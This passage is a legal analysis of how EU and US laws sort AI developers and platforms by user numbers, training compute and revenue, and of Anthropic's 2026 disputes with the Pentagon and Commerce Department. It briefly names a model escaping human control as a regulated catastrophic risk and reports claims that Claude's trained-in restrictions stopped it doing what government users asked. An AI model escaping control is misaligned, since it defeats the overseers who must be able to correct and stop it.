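Zalando and TikTok both challenged how the Commission counted their users, arguing that it had not set the method in a delegated act. Zalando lost because the Digital Services Act provides that the Commission "may" adopt such an act for designation, whereas TikTok won because the Act provides that it "shall" adopt one for fees.

| | Equality objection (Zalando, Amazon) | Legality objection (Meta, TikTok) |
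|---|---|---|
| What the court asks | Is there an acceptable reason for the distinction? | Did the authority use the power and the form that the law prescribes? |
| Comparison with other companies | Essential | Unnecessary |
| Strictness | Lenient where the legislature has broad discretion | Strict |
| What a win achieves | The distinction falls, at least in its current form | The authority can usually adopt the same rule again in the correct form |

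The equal treatment and legality objections can also conflict. The Commission's common method treated platforms more equally than their own counts did, but the Court still annulled the decisions. A legality objection is often the better way to delay a rule, but a company that wants to remove the rule usually needs to challenge its substance.

### The AI Act's systemic-risk tier

The DSA already affects some AI products. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings over how X deployed the chatbot Grok on its platform. The AI Act, which regulates the underlying models, also has an upper tier.

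Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A second tier of rules covers models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act links to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model can enter that tier in two ways.

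1. *By presumption.* Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers).
2. *By designation.* The Commission can place a model below that line in the tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, its training data, its test results and how many people use it.

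A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. Because companies plan large training runs well in advance, the notification can be due before training ends. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can reject the argument if the evidence is too weak. A provider whose model the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

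Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Act exempts open-source providers from some documentation duties, unless their model poses a systemic risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

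The DSA sets a fixed threshold, while the AI Act's threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, so the AI Act already gives developers something close to what Amazon wanted. This was feasible for the EU because very few companies train models at that scale, and each can supply detailed evidence about its own models.

### One model on each side of 10^25

Suppose two companies each train a language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. By a common rule of thumb, training such a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data.

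- Cedar trains on 15 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations.
- Elm trains on 18 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^11 × 1.8 × 10^13 = 1.08 × 10^25 operations.

Elm used 20% more computation than Cedar, which would usually make only a small difference to what a model can do. But Elm's developer must notify the Commission and take on the four extra duties, while Cedar's developer has only the basic ones.

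Elm's developer could argue, probably correctly, that the models are comparable in light of the Act's purpose because they can do the same damage. The extra duties are plainly a disadvantage. But under the test in the Amazon case, the developer would have to show that computation is an arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate measure of risk. The legislature has a decent answer, because more computation has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the amount of computation before anyone can test the finished model.

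Computation is still a weaker measure than user numbers. Each additional marketplace user is one more person a dangerous product could reach, while computation only helps predict what a model can do. The prediction gets worse as training methods improve, because a newer model can match an older one with much less computation. Better methods could therefore make Cedar the more dangerous of the two.

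The Act deals with this in three ways. Elm's developer can try to rebut the presumption, although exceeding the threshold by only 8% is not a "specific characteristic" of the model. Test results showing that Elm is far behind the leading models would be a better argument. The Commission can designate Cedar. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

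The Commission's duty to update the threshold may become the most important of these in court. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that developers had already trained more than 30 models on the scale of GPT-4, which was itself probably above the threshold. The threshold was sensible when the EU adopted it in 2024, but it could eventually cover many ordinary models. Elm's developer could then argue that the Commission had neglected its duty to update it. That legality objection would be stronger than a complaint about Cedar.

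#### Measuring the computation

The totals above leave out computation used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model before release, which the Act's preamble also counts. If Cedar's developer uses another 1.5 × 10^24 operations for fine-tuning, Cedar's total becomes 1.05 × 10^25 and it enters the tier too.

Estimates are also imprecise. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept a margin of error of 30%, so Cedar's true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25 and Elm's as low as 7.6 × 10^24, which would put Cedar above the line and Elm below it. Zalando made the same complaint, and the likely answer is also the same, that each company must make an honest estimate by a reliable method and the Commission must check those that report just under the line.

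Elm's developer would probably fail if it tried TikTok's argument that a counting method which affects everyone belongs in a delegated act and not in guidelines. Article 53 allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts on how to measure such quantities but does not require it to, so the AI Act is closer to the DSA's rule on designation than to its rule on fees. The argument would be stronger if the Commission treated its guidelines as binding and rejected a reasonable estimate merely because the developer had used another method.

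The DSA and the AI Act also differ in when a company can sue. Under the DSA, each designated platform receives a decision that it can challenge. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations enters the AI Act's upper tier without such a decision, so its developer may have to wait until the Commission rejects its rebuttal or fines it before asking the EU courts to examine the threshold. The Commission's appeal in the Amazon case could narrow what the developer may argue at that point.

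### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are short and broadly worded. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice that spell them out. Independent experts drafted the first code with input from companies, researchers and civil society. The Commission published it in July 2025 and found it adequate on 1 August. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern every provider, while the safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk.

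Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a framework for managing risks and applies it to each model. It must always examine four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

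Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed in 2025. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

A signatory can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, whereas a company that refuses to sign must do so by other adequate means. The code does not give signatories the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives. But the Commission announced in its guidelines that it would concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, and that other companies could expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take code commitments into account when it sets fines.

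#### Is it unequal to supervise signatories more lightly?

Two developers with equally capable models above the threshold are comparable even if only one signed the code, because the Act imposes the same duties on both for the same reason. They differ in how closely the Commission watches them. Closer scrutiny can be a real disadvantage, since answering requests takes staff time and a company can be fined for incorrect answers.

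The Commission has a reasonable justification for treating signatories of the code differently. A signatory has already described what it will do, in a format officials know, so they can check its conduct against the description. They have to ask more questions to learn as much about a company that chose its own method. The code is also open to any provider, unlike a sandbox with few places. The lenient Amazon test would probably not apply, because it reflects a legislature's freedom to make political choices, but the justification should also pass the ordinary test.

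This justification does not cover every difference in treatment. Suppose the company that refused to sign the code sends the AI Office a complete account of its safety measures and a comparison with the code. The officials then know as much about it as about the signatory. If they still send it three times as many requests, they are most likely punishing it for refusing. A court would look for a reason connected with the model's risks or with gaps in the account.

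Meta's objection also raises a legality problem. If the code demands more than the Act, the Commission may not use heavier supervision to make everyone accept it, because only the legislature can add to the Act's duties. Article 56 lets the Commission give a code general validity across the EU through an implementing act. Until it does, a company that meets the Act in another way has complied, and the Commission cannot fine it for departing from the code. Defenders of the code can answer that it mostly turns vague duties into concrete steps. Whether a particular step goes too far depends on the article it carries out.

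#### Companies that signed in part

xAI's position is easier to analyse chapter by chapter. The reason for lighter supervision applies to safety, where xAI has made the same commitments as the other signatories. It does not apply to copyright and transparency, where the company must explain its own methods. If the Commission supervised xAI more heavily on safety because it had refused the copyright chapter, it would be treating like cases differently for a reason unrelated to safety.

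Equal treatment is harder to assess for fines. If a full signatory of the code of practice and a company that refused to sign both fail to report the same kind of serious incident, Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to count the signatory's commitments in its favour, but the signatory has also broken a public promise. A lower fine is easy to defend if the signatory had a working reporting system that failed once, but signing the code is no objective reason for leniency if the company never built such a system.

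The Commission has limited its freedom by publishing how it intends to supervise. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that an authority that publishes rules on how it will use its discretion cannot depart from them without reasons compatible with equal treatment. A company that signed the code could rely on that ruling if the Commission began supervising it more heavily than its competitors. A company that refused to sign could do the same if the Commission treated another non-signatory more leniently.

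## Revenue and compute thresholds in US state frontier AI laws

The EU sorts platforms by number of users and AI models by computation. California, New York and Illinois also start with computation, then use the developer's revenue to decide which companies have the heaviest duties. A company just above the revenue line would find an equality challenge even harder in an American court than Amazon did in Luxembourg, though it may have better arguments based on free speech.

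### Who the three laws cover

California adopted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. All three laws define their tiers in almost the same words.

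- A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's line. Fine-tuning and later modifications count towards the total.
- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory that belongs to a conglomerate counts as large, while one with a rich minority investor may not.

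Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers must also report critical safety incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

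According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how they decide whether a capability is dangerous, reduce the risk, protect unreleased models from theft and manage the models they use internally. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

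The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy most of this, with some additions.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
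| Filing with the state and a share of its costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The revenue threshold affects enforcement as well as duties, because these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot collect the penalty from it.

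California's bill set its revenue threshold at $100 million until late amendments in September 2025 raised it to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's original law instead covered companies that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million on computing overall. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's new revenue test is identical to California's.

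### Two developers either side of $500 million

Suppose two companies, Hazel and Rowan, each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The models score the same on every safety test, and both companies release them in March 2028. Hazel's revenue in 2027 was $490 million and Rowan's was $510 million.

Hazel publishes a page of basic facts about its model and must report serious incidents. Rowan must do both and also publish a framework, summarise its risk assessments, report on internal use to three state governments and hire an independent auditor for Illinois. It cannot lawfully operate its model in New York or Illinois until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the state's supervision costs. If supervision cost each state $4 million a year and eight large developers split the bill equally, Rowan would pay $1 million a year in total, which would also help cover the cost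 of reading Hazel's incident reports.

Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, Hazel would stay in the lower tier until January 2029 even if its revenue reached $2 billion in 2028. In Illinois, it would have 90 more days before the audit duty applied. It could release several more models in that time.

### Is revenue a sensible measure?

Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They quoted the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom had commissioned. The working group found generic developer-level thresholds generally undesirable because small companies can build influential and risky models, and a revenue test may catch big companies from other industries that are only trying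 out AI. When Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, he similarly warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the largest ones.

The objection that a revenue test could catch companies from other industries carries little weight against these laws, because the test applies only to companies that exceed the compute threshold. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue is outside the laws unless it trains a frontier model.

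The working group's example of a small company with a powerful model was the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion active parameters per token. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the state threshold. The compute threshold would therefore have exempted V3 whatever DeepSeek earned, which makes the example better evidence about compute as a measure than about revenue.

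Defenders of the revenue threshold reply that it reflects a company's capacity to comply. The committee's analysis describes large frontier developers as "better-resourced". Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

The argument about capacity is weak for firms close to the threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice would need almost 70 million hours to reach 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. By that estimate, Hazel spent $280 million on its model, so it could surely afford to write a framework. Revenue also doesn't include money raised from investors. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product.

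A better defence of revenue thresholds is that revenue partly reflects how widely people use a company's models, much as user numbers do for platforms. But the frameworks must also cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, and this defence does not apply to those risks.

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues more broadly for regulating large AI companies rather than individual models. It argues that rules based on a model's characteristics may go out of date quickly, and that American law already regulates whole companies in finance and insurance, where risky products also change fast. Duties such as protecting models from theft concern the whole company, which is a good reason for a company-level test but not necessarily for a revenue test. New York's original test was also company-level, and it would have covered both Hazel and Rowan.

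Capability tests would track danger more closely. LawAI, a research institute, recommends using compute as a first filter and capability evaluations as a complement. It says a definition should track risk, resist circumvention, and be clear and flexible. A revenue threshold is clear, and counting affiliates makes it fairly hard to circumvent, but it tracks risk poorly. California's is also inflexible, because the state can change the figure only by passing another law.

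SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether a company can learn early that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Revenue thresholds do better than capability thresholds on the first two criteria, partly because a developer cannot test a model's capabilities until it has trained the model.

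### Why an equality challenge would probably fail

Rowan might sue, arguing that the state may not treat two equally dangerous developers differently because of a $20 million difference in revenue. Rowan could not bring a class-of-one claim, since the threshold applies to every company above it. The court would use rational-basis review, and two precedents would make Rowan's case very difficult to win.

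In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting or replacing lenses without a prescription but exempted sellers of ready-made glasses. Justice Douglas wrote that reform "may take one step at a time" and begin with the part of a problem that seems most acute to the legislature. California's legislators gave much the same reasoning in SB 53. They wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but added that such companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation might then be necessary.

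*FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) concerned a rule that required a local franchise for satellite television systems linking separately owned buildings, but not for similar systems in buildings under common ownership. The Court reasoned that Congress might have treated common ownership as a rough sign that the costs of regulation would outweigh its benefits. It called the exact position of such a line "virtually unreviewable", because any line puts some people with almost equally strong claims on different sides. It also held that a legislature may act on rational speculation without evidence.

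Rowan could therefore lose even if its best evidence proved that the two models are equally capable and that nobody studied whether $500 million was the right figure. The state could answer that bigger companies can comply more easily, that officials have limited time, or that bigger companies' models reach more people. Rowan would have to rule out all of these reasons.

Illinois lost such a case in *Morey v. Doud* (1957), when the Supreme Court struck down the state's licensing law for sellers of money orders because it exempted American Express by name. The Court overruled that decision in *New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976), describing it as the only one in half a century to strike down a purely economic regulation on equality grounds alone. Challengers still win occasionally in lower courts if a law seems to have no purpose except protecting an established industry. In 2013, for example, a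 federal appeals court struck down a Louisiana rule that let only funeral directors sell coffins. Rowan could hardly make that argument about a rule that favours smaller companies.

The Illinois constitution may give Rowan a slightly better chance. Like Utah's, it restricts special laws, and Illinois courts also review such laws under a rational-basis test, but they have applied the test more strictly. In *Best v. Taylor Machine Works* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court relied partly on this restriction to strike down a $500,000 cap on certain damages for injured people.

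### When a size exemption affects speech

Courts scrutinize a size threshold much more strictly if it decides which speakers bear a burden. In 1971 Minnesota began taxing the paper and ink that publications used, and in 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 worth that each publication used in a year. The tax rate was 4%, so the exemption saved each publication up to $4,000 a year. Only 11 publishers, which produced 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers, owed any tax in 1974. The Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid $608,634, about two thirds of the $893,355 the state collected.

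In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the press that, because of an exemption, fell on only a few papers. The Court found no sign that legislators wanted to punish anyone, and Justice Rehnquist pointed out in dissent that the company that sued would have owed more under the ordinary sales tax. But the majority worried that a government with the power to tax a few newspapers could use it to threaten them.

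The decision has limits. In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the Court let Arkansas tax cable television while exempting newspapers, because the tax was a general sales tax and covered about a hundred cable operators with varied programming.

The closest parallel to Minnesota's tax on paper and ink is the charge that New York and Illinois impose on large frontier developers, of which there are few. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are its developer's speech. If they decided that they are, computation would resemble paper and ink, and the charge would look a little like Minnesota's tax. The states have a good reply, because the money covers only the cost of running the laws. In *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), the Court allowed a town to charge marchers for the cost of policing a parade. A large special tax on frontier developers would be much harder to defend.

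#### The duty to publish a safety framework

The framework raises a different problem because the state is compelling a company to speak. Under *Zauderer* (1985), governments may require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts usually apply a much stricter test to other compelled speech.

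Two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California help a developer challenging a state frontier AI law. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that made social media companies with revenue of at least $100 million report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a requirement that companies report how their online services might harm children. The court found both requirements probably unconstitutional because they made companies express views on contested subjects.

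California can distinguish its AI law from these. People disagree about what counts as hate speech, but hardly anyone defends helping strangers make biological weapons. The framework concerns the developer's own product, and according to the committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for what the framework must contain. The legislature also found that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks. A developer could answer that experts dispute whether a model could escape human control, and that the law makes the company discuss a risk it may consider imaginary. New York's law is somewhat more open to challenge because it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California and Illinois require them to describe only their approach.

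If a court applied the strict test, the revenue threshold would weaken the state's case. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a California notice requirement for unlicensed pregnancy clinics was probably invalid, partly because it covered a "curiously narrow subset of speakers". Rowan could quote the legislature's statement that smaller developers may become dangerous and ask why Hazel can stay silent. The statement would count against the state under the strict test, although it helps the state under *Lee Optical*.

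### The interstate commerce objection

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in those states as well as elsewhere. Companies may object that a single state should not govern the whole country. The U.S. Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily.

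*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made the objection harder to win. California bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in less than 24 square feet each, and almost all the pork eaten there comes from other states. The producers admitted that the rule did not discriminate against them, but argued that a state may not control farming elsewhere. All nine justices refused to treat a law as almost automatically unconstitutional because it has such effects. The producers also argued that the costs outweighed the benefits, and lost that point 5–4. Six justices still thought that courts could weigh costs against benefits in some cases.

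Rowan would face the same duties wherever it had its headquarters, so it could not claim discrimination. It would have to show a substantial burden on interstate commerce, which the shared definitions make difficult. It can meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and can largely use one framework in all three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The burden argument would become stronger if more states adopted thresholds or duties that conflicted.

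New York's law does make one distinction based on location, exempting accredited colleges and universities "in New York State" when they do academic research on AI models. A university in Boston that trained a frontier model and used it partly in New York would not be exempt. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Maine tax exemption that favoured charities serving mainly local people, so the university would have a promising case. That argument would not help Rowan much, because a commercial developer is hardly comparable to a university.

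### Lawsuits and federal intervention

No company appears to have challenged any of the three laws in court by the end of November 2026, probably partly because New York's and Illinois's rules had not yet taken effect. The major developers also had less to object to, because they had published safety frameworks before California required them.

The closest relevant lawsuit concerns a different California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. AB 2013 has no revenue threshold, so the case will not test revenue tiers, but a ruling on compelled speech would matter to the laws that use them.

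The federal government could be a more serious opponent. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he named interference with interstate commerce as one possible ground. On that ground, the department would face the same obstacle as any other challenger, the Supreme Court's decision in *Pork Producers*.

Congress could override these state laws, which courts are unlikely to strike down. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, so duties would still depend on company size. A company that challenged this federal distinction would face the same lenient test, since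 *Beach* itself concerned an act of Congress.

California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A developer could therefore avoid part of the law through a contract that its rivals don't have. That difference in treatment would be harder to defend than the revenue threshold, because it would depend on what one company had negotiated with the federal government.

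## Anthropic in 2026: rules addressed to one company

Rules in California, New York and Illinois apply to any company that crosses their thresholds. In 2026, the US government twice addressed a rule to Anthropic by name. In March the Pentagon excluded the company and its Claude models from military supply chains. In June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Neither order covered the other American companies that sold powerful models.

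### From a contract dispute to a designation

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the background, most of it undisputed, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's current name for itself. Anthropic let military users do things it forbade to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It could enforce these two prohibitions only through the contract, because it could neither read the military's prompts nor alter a model after handing it over. On these terms the Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

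In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, threatening otherwise to designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

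Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, adding that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several agencies cut off access the same day. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March.

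### Two statutes with different wording

Hegseth relied on two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring contractors. Both require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. An analysis in Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either statute.

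| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| What the exclusion protects | National security systems | Covered information technology products |
| Where a company can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

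Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and filed both on 9 March.

### What the courts decided

#### The interim rulings

In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation until she could decide the case. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still change suppliers by lawful means.

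The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 exclusion but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

#### California, 27 August: for Anthropic

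Judge Lin's final decision went against the government on almost every claim.

- *Free speech.* A company must show that its speech was a substantial motive for a measure that would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government can then prove that it would have acted anyway. Lin found that it had not. The Pentagon's own risk memorandum complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the same contract limits had worried nobody for two years.
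- *Due process.* The government gave Anthropic no chance to respond before the measures took effect, and showed no urgency that would excuse this.
- *The statutory definition.* Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage by an adversary. A supplier that openly insists on contract terms is doing something else.
- *Procedure.* The Pentagon never discussed less intrusive measures. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract.
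- *Pretext.* Michael's memorandum called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat on 2 March. Two days later he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.
- *The ban on contractors.* The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not shown clearly enough where those powers ended.

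#### Washington, 25 September: for the Pentagon

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, found ample support for the Pentagon's fear that Claude might not work when needed. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation already under way.

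The majority rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision. It rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted in response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its support for regulating AI.

Much of the case depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the definition covers only people with hostile intent. The majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for any reason. Its test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court. Judge Henderson, dissenting, read the statute as aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned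 that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon thinks unreasonable.

#### How far the rulings conflict

Both courts could be right about the definition of a supply chain risk, because "an adversary" who might "subvert" a system is narrower than "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Their findings on motive contradict each other. Hegseth made both decisions on the same day, but Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit found that it objected to a contract term.

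Nobody can inspect a trained model and list everything it will refuse to do, and a commander may reasonably prefer a supplier with no reservations about lawful orders. These are sound practical concerns, but they mainly justify buying from another supplier, which Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do. The government replied that ending its own contracts would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin pointed out that the Michael memorandum never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already seemed able to handle it.

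On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The full court had apparently not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing. He counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

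For now the § 4713 exclusion stands, so companies cannot use Claude in the Pentagon work it covers. Lin's decision lets them use Claude in their other business, unless a higher court reverses it.

### The export letter of 12 June

In the second order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it withdrew both models worldwide. In a later letter, Commerce exempted a list of trusted partners from the requirement.

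#### An "is informed" notice

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations. It usually publishes a rule that describes an item and a destination, and every exporter then needs a licence for that combination. It can also notify one company by private letter that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation.

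Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters often precede a public rule for the whole industry. The article calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered almost everyone who was not American, while earlier letters restricted sales to particular buyers.

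#### The two legal bases

Commerce cited a statute and a regulation, § 744.22, which restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the regulation an odd choice for an order about all foreign nationals. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

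The statute is a better fit. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act requires Commerce to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Subsection (b)(1) allows interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. But the controls apply to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. Commerce would have to show that it had identified these models in that way, or persuade a court that an interim control can come first.

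#### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Even a valid notice can require a licence only for exports. Under the regulations, exporting includes sending an item out of the country. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

When a user of Fable 5 types a question and receives an answer, the model's weights (the numbers set during training that make up the model) stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review argues that this is hardly a release of the model. The Bureau explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. But the letter probably could cover foreign staff at Anthropic who work directly with the weights.

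Commerce can answer that a model is unlike other cloud software because users can extract its abilities. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering a program from its object code, the version a computer runs. Such reverse engineering is possible but laborious, and the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule.

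Rozenshtein suggests a different argument for the government, that some answers might themselves be exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks, so an answer explaining how to build one might be an export. This would justify controlling dangerous answers. To justify banning every answer to every foreigner, the government would also have to claim that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest.

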